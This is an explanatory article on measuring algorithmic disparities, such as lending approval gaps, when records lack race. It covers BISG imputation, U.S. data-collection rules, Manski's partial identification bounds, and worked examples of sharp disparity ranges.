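# Partial identification of algorithmic disparities, and when a single estimate is misleading

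## What a disparity estimate measures and what the data leave out

An algorithmic disparity is a difference in how a decision rule treats groups of people, such as a gap between the loan approval rates of White and Black applicants. Lenders, health insurers, courts and tax authorities use algorithms to make or guide decisions, and regulators and researchers measure disparities to learn whether those decisions disadvantage one group more than another. The decision records often omit group membership. Many analysts predict it from other information and publish a single estimate of the disparity. Partial identification, a body of methods from econometrics, instead gives every value of the disparity that is consistent with the records, usually a range.

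People can agree on the size of a disparity while disagreeing about whether it is acceptable. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, roughly the intentional use of group membership against someone, from disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral policy harms one group more. An algorithm that never receives race as an input can still have a disparate impact, because its other inputs may differ between groups. How large a disparity is acceptable depends on the law and the setting, but applying any such standard requires measuring the disparity first.

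### The quantities

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) describes the problem with a few variables. The decision, Ŷ, equals 1 when it is positive, such as when a lender approves a loan. The true outcome, Y, is the fact that would justify the decision. In lending, Y equals 1 for an applicant who would repay if approved. The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups whose decisions are compared. By convention, a is the group that is usually advantaged and b is the group that is not.

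Suppose a lender decides on 1,500 applications and (unrealistically) someone knows the group and true outcome of every applicant, including those the lender refused.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 720 | 240 |
| Would repay, refused | 80 | 60 |
| Would default, approved | 40 | 40 |
| Would default, refused | 160 | 160 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 500 |

Demographic disparity is the rate of positive decisions in group a minus the rate in group b:

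$$\delta_{DD} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

The lender approved 760 of 1,000 applicants in a and 280 of 500 in b, so the demographic disparity is 76% minus 56%, or 20 percentage points. Part of that gap reflects a difference in the applicants, since 80% of group a would repay and only 60% of group b. True positive rate disparity removes this part by counting only people whose true outcome is positive:

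$$\delta_{TPRD} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b, Y=1)$$

The lender approved 90% of creditworthy applicants from group a (720 of 800) and 80% from group b (240 of 300), a gap of 10 percentage points. Computer scientists use the term "demographic parity" when overall approval rates are equal across groups, and "equality of opportunity" when approval rates among creditworthy applicants are equal. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains both terms in a survey of the field.

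Two related measures are the disparity in true negative rates and the disparity in positive predictive value. The true negative rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender refuses, which is 80% in both groups here. Positive predictive value is the share of approved applicants who repay, which is about 95% in a and 86% in b. Different measures can suggest different conclusions about which group the lender favors. Someone who looked only at predictive value might conclude that the lender was more lenient toward group b, although it refused creditworthy members of b twice as often as creditworthy members of a.

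### Why the records lack group membership

All these calculations need the table's two columns, but in much of American lending the law prevents lenders from collecting the data to fill them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in credit, but Regulation B, through which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act, also forbids lenders to collect most of the information that would reveal it. Under *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender generally may not ask applicants their sex, race, colour, religion or national origin. The most important exception for research is home lending, where federal rules require many mortgage lenders to ask about race and report the answers. A lender may also ask during a self-test of its own compliance, if it tells applicants that they need not answer, or when it needs the information to decide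 who qualifies for a special-purpose credit programme. For credit cards, car loans and student loans, the restriction hampers both regulators and lenders' own compliance officers.

Small-business credit records are due to improve. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*, covered lenders must start collecting the required data on January 1, 2028, with reporting to follow in 2029. The final rule drops the more detailed race and ethnicity categories.

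The CFPB also amended parts of Regulation B in 2026. The amendments took effect on July 21 and, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, eliminate the "effects test", the regulation's version of disparate impact. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes on October 29. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). If the amendments stand, lenders will have one less legal reason to measure their disparities. The general ban on asking applicants their race remains, so a car lender still may not routinely ask, whatever the court decides about the effects test.

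Health insurers lack data on race because collecting it is expensive and people hesitate to state their race for fear of discrimination. In *Building a Foundation of Equity Data for Action* (2024), Rachel Harrington of the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which accredits health plans, reports that the share of commercial plan members with race on file rose from 44% in 2020 to 57% in 2023. Over the same period, the share who had reported their own race rose only from 29% to 32%. Harrington thinks imputation, which fills blanks with statistical predictions, probably drove the growth. A good part of the race data in an insurer's files may therefore already be predicted.

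*Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care* (Gourevitch, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used data from Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, a large insurer that had self-reported race for 19% of members and imputed it for the other 81%. The insurer uses the same data to give health systems financial rewards for improving equity.

Doctors' records are more complete but also have gaps. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026) matched the primary care records of 5.86 million patients to their census responses. Race and ethnicity were missing from the care records of 19.3% of the patients, and for another 8.0% the care record and the census disagreed. So even race and ethnicity data with no missing entries can be wrong, or at least differ from what the same patients reported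 elsewhere.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, the IRS may collect only what it needs to administer the tax laws, which take no account of race (reported in The Tax Adviser's *Tax equity research lacks demographic data, GAO reports*). *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared audit rates for Black and other taxpayers, although neither the researchers nor the IRS could observe anyone's race. The Treasury imputed race for a report on tax expenditures in January 2023. As of March 2025, according to GAO, it had not indicated whether future work would rely on imputation or on data from other agencies. The European Union's data protection law also restricts the collection of personal data that reveal racial or ethnic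 origin.

### Two datasets that do not join

An auditor therefore usually has two incomplete datasets. The main one comes from the lender, insurer or agency and contains decisions, perhaps true outcomes, and some facts about each person, such as surname and address. The auxiliary one, typically built from the census, relates surnames and addresses to race but contains no loans, treatments or audits. The variables that appear in both datasets are called proxies, written Z, and help to predict the attribute missing from the main dataset.

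Kallus and colleagues illustrate the setting with an applicant called Jones in ZIP code 94122. The lender's file shows that Jones got the loan and defaulted, but it doesn't include Jones's race. The auxiliary file gives only the racial makeup of people with that surname and ZIP code, who are 47% White and 31% Asian or Pacific Islander.

A common identifier such as a Social Security number would let the auditor match the files person by person. Ouyang and colleagues could do something close to this because they worked inside the Census Bureau's secure computing environment, where a matching system assigned an anonymous key to 97.7% of eligible patients. Few auditors have that kind of access, and without it, more data of the same kind does not help match the files. With unlimited records, the auditor would know exactly how decisions and outcomes vary with the proxies, P(Ŷ, Y, Z), and how group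 membership varies with the proxies, P(A, Z). But a disparity depends on how decisions vary with group membership, and no record contains both. Statisticians call the disparity identified if these two distributions determine a single value for it, which does not depend on the number of records.

The two datasets also have to be comparable. The simplest assumption is that both are random samples from the same population. The main results need only a weaker assumption, that the probability of belonging to each group, given a surname and address, is the same among loan applicants as in the census. The mix of surnames and addresses can differ between the two.

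### How surname and address become a probability

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) is the standard way to use the auxiliary data. Health researchers and financial regulators have widely adopted it. The CFPB used it in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers.

The method applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let r be a racial group, s a surname and g a place of residence. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, write the BISG probability in a form equivalent to

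$$P(r \mid s,g) = \frac{P(r)\,P(s \mid r)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r')\,P(s \mid r')\,P(g \mid r')}$$

The numerator multiplies the group's share of the population, the share of the group with that surname, and the share of the group living in that place. The denominator adds up the same product over all groups, so that the probabilities sum to one. The surname figures come from a published Census Bureau table, and the residence figures come from the census or the American Community Survey.

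Take a population with two groups, 80% in a and 20% in b. Suppose a certain surname belongs to 2 in every 1,000 members of a and 6 in every 1,000 members of b, while a certain neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 10,000 members of a and 4 in every 10,000 members of b. For a person with that surname and address the products are

- group a: 0.8 × 0.002 × 0.0001 = 0.00000016
- group b: 0.2 × 0.006 × 0.0004 = 0.00000048

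The probability of belonging to b is 0.48/(0.16 + 0.48), or 75%. The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before any evidence, the odds of b against a are 1 to 4. The surname is three times as common in b as in a, and living in the neighbourhood is four times as common, so the odds become 12 to 4, or 3 to 1. The surname alone would have given a probability of 43%, and the address alone 50%.

A group's starting share of the population matters as much as the evidence from a surname. Most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black, as Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) point out in *lBISG*, even though the name looks Asian and may well be on a list of Asian surnames.

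Multiplying the 3 by the 4 is legitimate only if surname and address are independent given race, meaning that once we know someone belongs to b, their surname doesn't help us predict where they live. McCartan and colleagues find this assumption reasonable for a White person called Smith. It is less reasonable for an Asian person called Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. This is because the category "Asian" combines people of Indian, Chinese, Filipino and other origins, who have different surnames and live in different places.

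The Census Bureau lists only surnames that appear at least 100 times, so BISG can use only the address for a person with a rarer name. The 2010 surname table also combines Asians and Pacific Islanders. The census undercounts minority groups and goes out of date as people move, and a lender's applicants may not resemble the national population. When they don't, McCartan and colleagues advise replacing the national racial shares with those of the people under study, if the analyst knows or can estimate them.

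A variant called BIFSG adds first names. In the odds form, this means multiplying once more, by how much more common the first name is in one group than in the other. Chasalow and colleagues combine lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can generate, with data on where the groups live. Their method doesn't need a table of names by race, so it extends BISG-style prediction to places and ethnic groups for which no such table exists.

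### Predicting race and estimating a disparity are different tasks

BISG predicts race well. *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race* had to use it because credit reports contain no race data, and cites concordance statistics of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four main groups. Concordance is the chance that a randomly chosen member of a group receives a higher predicted probability of belonging to it than a randomly chosen non-member, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Researchers also find BISG probabilities generally well calibrated, meaning that about 75% of the people given a 75% chance of belonging to a group do belong to it.

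None of these scores involves the lender's decision. If BISG is exactly right about 100 applicants who share the surname and neighbourhood of the worked example, 75 belong to group b and 25 to group a. If the lender approved 60 of them, the disparity depends on how those approvals divide between the two groups, and a better estimate of the group sizes would not reveal that division. Only proxies that made membership certain would remove the problem, and surnames and addresses are far from doing so. Kallus and colleagues observe that evaluations of BISG have concentrated on classification accuracy rather than the effect on disparity estimates, mostly because that effect is usually unknowable.

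Researchers can check disparity estimates against voter files in some southern states, which record the race that voters report. In North Carolina, McCartan and colleagues found that BISG's probabilities were accurate and generally well calibrated. But the most popular method of estimating a disparity from those probabilities put the gap between White and Black voters in Democratic registration at 24.1 percentage points, when the true gap was 54.6.

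## What it means for a quantity to be identified

Unrecorded race causes a more complicated version of the problem that missing answers cause in any survey. Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of a large population would say yes to a yes-or-no question. She asks 1,000 people drawn at random from that population. Of these, 800 answer, and 480 of those say yes.

If all 200 people who didn't answer would have said no, the answer is 480 in 1,000, or 48%. If they would all have said yes, it is 680 in 1,000, or 68%. Leaving aside chance in who was picked, the answer must lie between 48% and 68%, and could be anywhere in that range. The economist Charles Manski published this bound in 1989. According to Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, his example was a researcher who interviews homeless people and returns six months later to learn how many have found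 a home, but can locate only some of them.

The bound follows from splitting the population into people who answer and people who don't:

$$P(\text{yes}) = P(\text{yes}\mid\text{answers})\,P(\text{answers}) + P(\text{yes}\mid\text{silent})\,P(\text{silent})$$

The survey supplies every term on the right except P(yes | silent), which could be anything from 0 to 1. Filling in the numbers gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, plus 0.2 times the unknown share, so the result lies between 0.48 and 0.68. The width of this range, 0.2, equals the share of people who did not answer.

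The same reasoning works for an average if the answers have a smallest and a largest possible value. The analyst fills in the missing answers first with the smallest value and then with the largest. Income has no upper limit, so if some people don't state theirs, the average has no upper bound either. The median can still be bounded. If a fifth of people don't state their income, say 200 of 1,000, the median for everyone lies between the 37.5th and the 62.5th percentile of the stated incomes. It is at the lower limit if those 200 are all poorer than everyone who answered, because the middle person of the 1,000 is then about the 300th poorest of the 800 who answered.

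### The definition

The general definition of identification starts with the full distribution, P, which describes the population completely, including facts that nobody recorded. For the survey, P consists of the share of people who respond, the share of respondents who say yes, and the share of nonrespondents who would say yes. The observable distribution, O(P), is the part of P that unlimited data of the same kind would reveal, so here it leaves out how nonrespondents would answer. The quantity of interest is θ(P), here the share of yes in the whole population. The analyst's assumptions limit the full distributions to a set of admissible ones, 𝒫.

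The quantity θ is identified if any two admissible full distributions that imply the same observable distribution also give the same θ:

$$\text{for all } P, P' \in \mathcal{P}: \quad O(P) = O(P') \;\Rightarrow\; \theta(P) = \theta(P')$$

*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) proposes this definition, in slightly different notation, as a common form for the many definitions that statisticians and economists had used.

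Two full distributions are observationally equivalent if they imply the same observable distribution, so no amount of data of the given kind could tell them apart. To show that a quantity is not identified, it's enough to find one observationally equivalent pair that gives it different values. In the survey, suppose 80% of people answer and 60% of those say yes. Suppose also that everyone who didn't answer would have said no under P and yes under P′. The pollster would see the same data either way, but θ is 48% under P and 68% under P′.

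Showing that a quantity is identified takes more work, because the condition has to hold for every pair. The usual shortcut is to write θ as a formula that contains only observable quantities. The response rate is identified because it is observable.

When a quantity isn't identified, the next question is which values remain. The partial identification set contains every value of θ that some admissible full distribution gives while implying the observable distribution that actually occurred, Q:

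$$\Theta(Q) = \{\theta(P) : P \in \mathcal{P},\; O(P) = Q\}$$

For the survey, this set is the interval from 48% to 68%. A quantity is identified at Q when the set contains just one value. That can depend on Q. If everybody answers, the set shrinks to a point, even though the share of yes isn't identified in general. The set can also include every value that was possible before seeing the data, in which case the data carry no information about θ. Most cases lie between these extremes, and data on one quantity can limit the possible values of another. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) gives the example of an economist who has data on household spending on food and wants to know about clothing. If food takes up 30% of the average budget, clothing must take up between 0% and 70%.

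Bounds are sharp when they contain every compatible value and no others. Bounds of 40% to 75% are correct for the survey but not sharp, because 480 of the 1,000 people said yes, so 42% is impossible. To prove that the bounds of 48% to 68% are sharp, we have to produce an admissible full distribution for each value between them. For example, the share is 55% if 35% of the nonrespondents would have said yes.

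Sharpness is harder to get than this example suggests. Molinari describes a case in which two-thirds of people answer a question whose possible answers range from 0 to 3, and their answers are spread evenly over that interval. For any number t, the missing-answers bound gives a sharp range for the share of the population at or below t. But a curve can stay inside the range at every t and still not be a possible distribution. For example, one such curve puts 5/9 of the population at or below 1 and 6/9 at or below 2. That leaves only 1/9 between 1 and 2, when the people who answered already account for 2/9.

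An outer region is a set that contains all the compatible values and perhaps some impossible ones. It's often much easier to calculate, and it may be good enough. If a loose range for a disparity lies entirely above zero, so does the true disparity. But a loose range may include zero when the sharp one doesn't, and then it fails to establish the disparity's sign.

### More data and better data

Suppose the pollster now asks a million people, with the same response rate and the same split of answers. Now 480,000 people say yes and 200,000 don't answer. The range is still 48% to 68%, because the share of people who don't answer hasn't changed.

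A larger sample reduces sampling uncertainty. With 1,000 people, chance in who gets picked could easily move either end of the range by about 3 percentage points. With a million, it could move either end by about a tenth of a point. The 20-point gap between the ends would remain, because it isn't due to chance.

This makes the ordinary margin of error misleading when answers are missing. A pollster who ignores nonrespondents and reports 60% would attach a margin of about 3.4 points in the small survey and 0.1 points in the large one. The large survey would appear to place the answer between 59.9% and 60.1%, when the truth could be 50% or 65%. The margin measures how far the estimate might be from what the pollster would get by asking everyone and counting only those who answered, but not how far that figure is from the share of yes in the population.

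In 1949, the economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished identification from estimation. He proposed studying identification as if we knew the probability distribution of the observations exactly, although no finite number of observations could tell us that. Any uncertainty that would remain even then is an identification problem. Estimation comes afterwards and approximates a value from a finite sample. If θ isn't identified, as Lewbel points out, no estimator can reliably close in on it as the data grow. An analyst can still estimate the ends of the range, which in the survey only requires plugging in the sample shares.

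Getting answers from people who did not respond at first can narrow the range. Suppose interviewers go back and reach 100 of the 200 silent people, and 30 of them say yes. There are now 510 known yeses and 100 unknown answers, so the range runs from 51% to 61%. This is half as wide as before, whereas 999,000 extra interviews with new people did not narrow the range. The original guess of 60% is still possible, but only if 90 of the 100 people who remain silent would say yes.

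### What assumptions buy

To get a single number from the original survey, most analysts would assume that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did. This assumption is usually called "missing at random". Under it, 60% of the people who didn't answer would say yes, and so would 60% of the population. It is an identifying assumption because it reduces the partial identification set to one value.

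The pollster can't use the survey to test an assumption about how nonrespondents would have answered, because the only evidence would be their answers, which the pollster doesn't have. The pollster's records would be the same whether 10% or 60% of nonrespondents would have said yes.

Justifying the assumption requires knowing why the answers are missing. If a computer fault deleted every fifth answer, 60% is the right number to report, and a 20-point range would be needlessly cautious. If the question was about tax evasion and 200 people hung up on hearing it, 60% is a poor guess. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that the assumption is rarely credible when researchers only observe a population. He sees general agreement on it in just one setting, an ideal randomized experiment, where chance decides who gets which treatment and therefore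 whose outcomes under that treatment nobody sees. *Inference with Imputed Data* argues more generally that there is no panacea for missing data, because the same assumption can be credible in one study and not in another.

There are many options between assuming nothing and assuming enough for a single number:

| Share of the 200 silent people who would say yes | Share of yes in the population |
|---|---|
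| Anything from 0% to 100% | 48% to 68% |
| Between 40% and 80% | 56% to 64% |
| Between 50% and 70% | 58% to 62% |
| Exactly 60% | 60% |

Manski's law of decreasing credibility holds that stronger assumptions make the conclusions that rest on them less credible. In the table, each assumption implies the one above it, so it can't be more likely to be true than that one. But often neither of two assumptions implies the other, and then the law can't be used to rank them. For example, one analyst might assume that the silent people are at least as likely to say yes as everybody else (which gives 60% to 68%), and another that between 40% and 80% of them would say yes. The analysts then have to argue about how the silent people would answer. Manski once looked up "credible" in the *Oxford English Dictionary* and found that it and "believable" were defined in terms of each other. He accepts that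 credibility is subjective and may be impossible to define.

The law describes a dilemma for someone with a fixed set of data. Manski adds in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* that richer data can ease the dilemma but not remove it. The follow-up interviews, for example, narrowed the range without any new assumption about how silent people would answer.

Even the widest range depends on assumptions. As Manski (2003) writes in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, "Inference always requires assumptions about the population and the sampling process." The range from 48% to 68% assumes that the pollster drew people at random and that those who answered told the truth. If some of them lied, the true share could be below 48%. Whether a quantity is identified therefore depends on the assumptions.

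Data can contradict some assumptions. Suppose the pollster had assumed that at least 70% of the population would say yes. No full distribution fits both that assumption and the survey, so the partial identification set is empty. Basse and Bojinov call an assumption refutable if some observable distribution would rule it out. "Missing at random" is irrefutable here because, whatever the response rate and the answers, nonrespondents could have the same distribution of answers as respondents.

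Manski gives a more realistic example, about three clinicians and the survival of their patients. Taken separately, the data show that the probability of survival is between 0.4 and 0.7 for the first clinician's patients, between 0.2 and 0.6 for the second's, and between 0.5 and 1 for the third's. If the probability is assumed to be the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, which leaves 0.5 to 0.6. The second and third ranges alone give this result, even though the first is the narrowest.

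The data can refute the assumption that the groups have equal survival. If the second clinician's range had been 0.2 to 0.45, it would not have overlapped with the third's, and no common probability could have fitted the data. (In a real sample, the gap would also have to be too large to explain by chance.) But overlap is only weak support for the assumption. The ranges of 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1 are also compatible with survival probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, and if those are the true values, the answer of 0.5 to 0.6 is narrow and wrong for both groups.

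An analyst can also keep a single number by changing the question. "Of the people who answered, 60% said yes" is identified and true, but it isn't what the pollster wanted to know. Manski accuses many economists of doing this when they study a policy's effect only on the people for whom they can credibly estimate it, whether or not anyone needs to make a decision about those people. Supporters of such research call it a "credibility revolution". Lewbel thinks economics has gained from the attention to credibility, but that every approach depends on assumptions, only some of which are testable.

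### From pig iron to partial identification

Economists first ran into the problem when they tried to draw supply and demand curves. A demand curve shows how much buyers would purchase at each price, and a supply curve shows how much producers would sell. But the records contain only one price and one quantity for each year, the point where that year's curves cross. Lewbel traces the discovery to Philip Wright, who noticed in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron sloped the wrong way, with buyers seeming to want more as the price rose. It was actually a supply curve, because changes in demand from year to year had moved the crossing point along the supply curve.

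Lewbel's survey includes a simple model of this. Let q be the quantity, p the price and m the buyers' income, with u and e standing for other influences that are unrelated to income:

$$\text{supply: } q = s\,p + e \qquad\qquad \text{demand: } q = d\,p + k\,m + u$$

Income appears only in the demand equation. Solving the two equations together shows that one extra unit of income changes the price by k/(s − d) and the quantity by sk/(s − d). In the model, we can learn these two responses from the data. Dividing the quantity response by the price response gives s, the slope of supply. If extra income raises the price by 1 and the quantity by 2, then s = 2.

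The same two numbers do not identify the slope of demand, d. With s = 2, a demand curve with d = −1 and k = 3 produces responses of 1 and 2, and so does one with d = −2 and k = 4. Identifying s also requires that income affect demand, because if k = 0, both responses are zero and every value of s fits.

Wright published a method for using such outside influences in 1928, in an appendix to a later book. Koopmans named the problem "identifiability" in his 1949 paper. A year later, he and Olav Reiersøl wrote that it was reasonable to regard identification as part of choosing a model, provided that researchers did not choose a model because it made the quantity they cared about identifiable. The main worry about single estimates is still that researchers will choose models for this reason.

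For most of the twentieth century, economists treated identification as all or nothing, and if a quantity wasn't identified, they looked for stronger assumptions. But a few researchers derived bounds instead. In 1934 Ragnar Frisch derived bounds on the slope of a regression line when the explanatory variable is measured with error. In 1951 Maurice Fréchet worked out what the separate distributions of two variables imply about their joint distribution, which is the problem that arises when a lender's file and a census table can't be joined. In 1953 the sociologists Duncan and Davis showed with a numerical example that data on groups can put bounds on facts about individuals.

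In 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested that surveys should allow for the largest error that missing answers could cause. By 1977 Cochran had become less keen on this because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. His complaint is fair for many ranges, and a pollster in a close election can do little with one that is 20 points wide. But the range is that wide because the survey is missing answers, and reporting 60% instead adds no information about the voters who didn't answer.

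In papers from 1989 onwards, Manski turned the exceptions into a research programme. The analyst starts with what the data show under the weakest assumptions, then adds stronger ones and reports how each changes the range. This may produce a single number, but as Molinari explains, that isn't the goal. The term "partial identification" became common in the early 2000s. By Manski's account, the subject is now mainstream in econometrics but still at the fringe in statistics, epidemiology and computer science. Lewbel counts more than two dozen terms for kinds of identification, and argues that they all basically concern whether the observable population uniquely determines the quantity. When economists just say "identified", they usually mean that it does.

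### Underdetermination

Philosophers of science similarly call a theory underdetermined when the evidence fits a rival theory equally well. Observationally equivalent distributions are rivals in this sense. John Stuart Mill warned in *A System of Logic* that accounting for all the known phenomena doesn't make a hypothesis probably true, since a conflicting hypothesis sometimes accounts for them about as well.

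Manski thinks the closest match is what the philosopher Turnbull calls practical underdetermination, in which the evidence now available doesn't favour one theory over its rivals. But the two ideas differ slightly. A survey of ten people may leave us unable to choose between two theories only because it's small, and a bigger survey would settle the matter. Identification excludes that problem by assuming unlimited data of the same kind. It also comes in degrees. The pollster can't say which theory of the silent is correct, but can calculate exactly how much θ varies between the theories. Sometimes that is enough to answer the question. For example, the range of 48% to 68% rules out the possibility that more than 70% of the population would say yes.

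The Duhem–Quine thesis holds that we always test hypotheses together, so a failed prediction doesn't show which one is wrong. Likewise, an empty identified set doesn't show which assumption failed. If the clinicians' ranges had not overlapped, the reason might have been that the survival probabilities differed or that somebody recorded deaths incorrectly.

In an influential 1953 essay, Milton Friedman advised scientists to use criteria such as simplicity to choose among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, and admitted that the choice was partly arbitrary. Manski replies that he knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and that a decision maker need not pick one. The decision maker can instead choose a policy by looking at how it would perform under each hypothesis that fits the evidence or, as a Bayesian would, by giving each a probability.

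Most philosophers appear to be less worried. In a 2023 review, Kyle Stanford reported that most thinkers see no reason to believe less than the evidence justifies. In the survey, the evidence justifies believing that the share lies between 48% and 68%. Narrowing that range requires some knowledge of who refused to answer and why. Neither statistics nor philosophy can settle in advance whether the pollster knows this about those 200 people.

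## How a range of disparities arises when group membership is unrecorded

A lender's file contains a decision for every applicant, so it doesn't have the gaps the pollster faced. But the auditor can't see which decisions went to which group. Kallus and colleagues worked out how wide a range of possible disparities this leaves, and an example with two neighbourhoods illustrates most of the reasoning.

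Suppose 200 people apply for loans, 100 from each neighbourhood, and the neighbourhood is the only proxy.

| | Neighbourhood 1 | Neighbourhood 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of group a | 20 | 80 |
| Members of group b | 80 | 20 |
| Approved | 60 | 85 |
| Refused | 40 | 15 |

The first two rows come from the auxiliary dataset and the last two from the lender. We treat all the numbers as exact, with no sampling error. Each group has 100 members in total, so its approval rate in percent equals its number of approved members.

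### Filling in the tables

For the first neighbourhood, the auditor has the totals of a table but none of its cells:

| Neighbourhood 1 | Group a | Group b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | ? | ? | 60 |
| Refused | ? | ? | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The four totals are not enough to determine the four unknown cells. The row totals and the column totals both add up to 100, so any three of the four totals determine the other one. That leaves three independent equations for four unknowns, and so one degree of freedom. If the auditor learned any one cell, the auditor could find the other three by subtraction.

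Let x be the number of approved members of b. Then 60 − x members of a were approved, 80 − x members of b were refused, and x − 40 members of a were refused. None of these numbers can be negative, so x is between 40 and 60. The lender refused only 40 people, so at least 40 of the 80 members of b were approved, and it approved only 60 people in total, so x cannot be more than 60.

The second neighbourhood has 20 members of b but only 15 refusals, so at least 5 members of b were approved, and possibly all 20.

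The general rule is the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequality. For people with proxy value z, the share who both belong to group α and get approved must satisfy

$$\max\{0,\; P(A=\alpha\mid z)+P(\hat Y=1\mid z)-1\} \;\le\; P(A=\alpha,\hat Y=1\mid z) \;\le\; \min\{P(A=\alpha\mid z),\; P(\hat Y=1\mid z)\}$$

The overlap between two sets of people can't be larger than the smaller set. If their sizes add up to more than the whole population, they must overlap by at least the excess. In neighbourhood 1, 80% of people belong to group b and 60% were approved. These add up to 140%, so between 40% and 60% of people there are approved members of b.

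Adding the neighbourhoods together, the lender approved between 45 and 80 members of b. It approved 145 people in all, so the number of approved members of a is between 65 and 100. The demographic disparity, a minus b, is largest when the lender approved as few members of b as possible:

| Disparity +55 | a, nbhd 1 | b, nbhd 1 | a, nbhd 2 | b, nbhd 2 | All a | All b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
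| Approved | 20 | 40 | 80 | 5 | 100 | 45 |
| Refused | 0 | 40 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 55 |

It is smallest when the lender approved as many members of b as possible:

| Disparity −15 | a, nbhd 1 | b, nbhd 1 | a, nbhd 2 | b, nbhd 2 | All a | All b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0 | 60 | 65 | 20 | 65 | 80 |
| Refused | 20 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 35 | 20 |

The totals for each neighbourhood are the same in both tables, so the auditor would have the same two datasets in either case. Moving one approval from b to a within a neighbourhood raises the disparity by 2 points without changing the totals. In a large population the steps would be tiny and every value from −15 to +55 would be possible, which makes the range sharp.

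A lower approval rate in the neighbourhood with more members of b doesn't show that the lender favours a. Drawing that conclusion would require ecological inference, which means inferring facts about individuals from totals for groups. In the second table, members of b have a higher approval rate than members of a in both neighbourhoods, but most members of b live in the neighbourhood where the lender approves fewer people.

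In the second table, the lender refused all 20 members of a in neighbourhood 1 while approving three-quarters of their neighbours in b. Most people would find this hard to believe, and they may well be right, but they would be relying on what they know about lenders rather than on either dataset. The range from −15 to +55 includes every disparity that fits the two datasets, however odd the lending pattern behind it. The range does not show which values are more likely, so the data support the midpoint of +20 no better than either end.

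### The general formula

Real proxies take thousands of values, but each of them has a table like the ones above. Write p_a(z) and p_b(z) for the shares of the two groups among people with proxy value z, and q(z) for the share of those people whom the lender approves. With two groups, the ends of the range are

$$\delta_{DD}^{\min}=\frac{E[\max\{0,\,p_a(Z)+q(Z)-1\}]}{P(A=a)}-\frac{E[\min\{p_b(Z),\,q(Z)\}]}{P(A=b)}$$

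$$\delta_{DD}^{\max}=\frac{E[\min\{p_a(Z),\,q(Z)\}]}{P(A=a)}-\frac{E[\max\{0,\,p_b(Z)+q(Z)-1\}]}{P(A=b)}$$

where E is the average over all applicants. In the example, the first term of the minimum is the average of 0 and 0.65, divided by one half, which is 65%. The second term is the average of 0.6 and 0.2, divided by one half, which is 80%.

The minimum combines the lowest possible rate for a with the highest possible rate for b, and bounds of this kind aren't always sharp, because the two extremes may not be able to occur together. Here they can. With two groups, every approval that a loses goes to b, so the table that is worst for a is also the one that is best for b. The extremes in different neighbourhoods can also occur together, since neither dataset connects the split in one neighbourhood to the split in another. (An analyst who assumes such a connection can narrow the range.)

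The disparity can also be written with just one unknown:

$$\delta_{DD}=\left(\frac{1}{P(A=a)}+\frac{1}{P(A=b)}\right)P(A=a,\hat Y=1)-\frac{P(\hat Y=1)}{P(A=b)}$$

The auditor knows everything on the right-hand side except P(A=a, Ŷ=1), the share of all applicants who belong to group a and are approved. In the example, this share is between 32.5% and 50%, and the disparity is four times the share, minus 145 percentage points.

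This version gives a quick way to find the width of the range. Within a neighbourhood, the number of approvals that could belong to either group equals the smallest of the table's four totals. This number is 20 in neighbourhood 1 (the members of a) and 15 in neighbourhood 2 (the refusals), or 35 altogether. Moving one of these approvals from one group to the other changes the disparity by 2 points, so the range is 70 points wide.

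Each approval matters more when one group is small. With 20 members of b and 180 of a, moving one approval from one group to the other would change the disparity by about 5.6 points instead of 2. When the decision is rare, the range is narrow but may still be useless. Suppose a tax authority audits one person in each of the two neighbourhoods. The disparity in audit rates must lie between −2 and +2 points, which is a wide range when the overall audit rate is only 1%. Both audits could have fallen on members of a, or both on members of b.

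### When the data give a single value

Kallus and colleagues prove that demographic disparity is unidentified whenever the proxy leaves both the group and the decision uncertain for a positive share of the population. To prove this, they construct two full distributions that imply the same observable distribution but different disparities.

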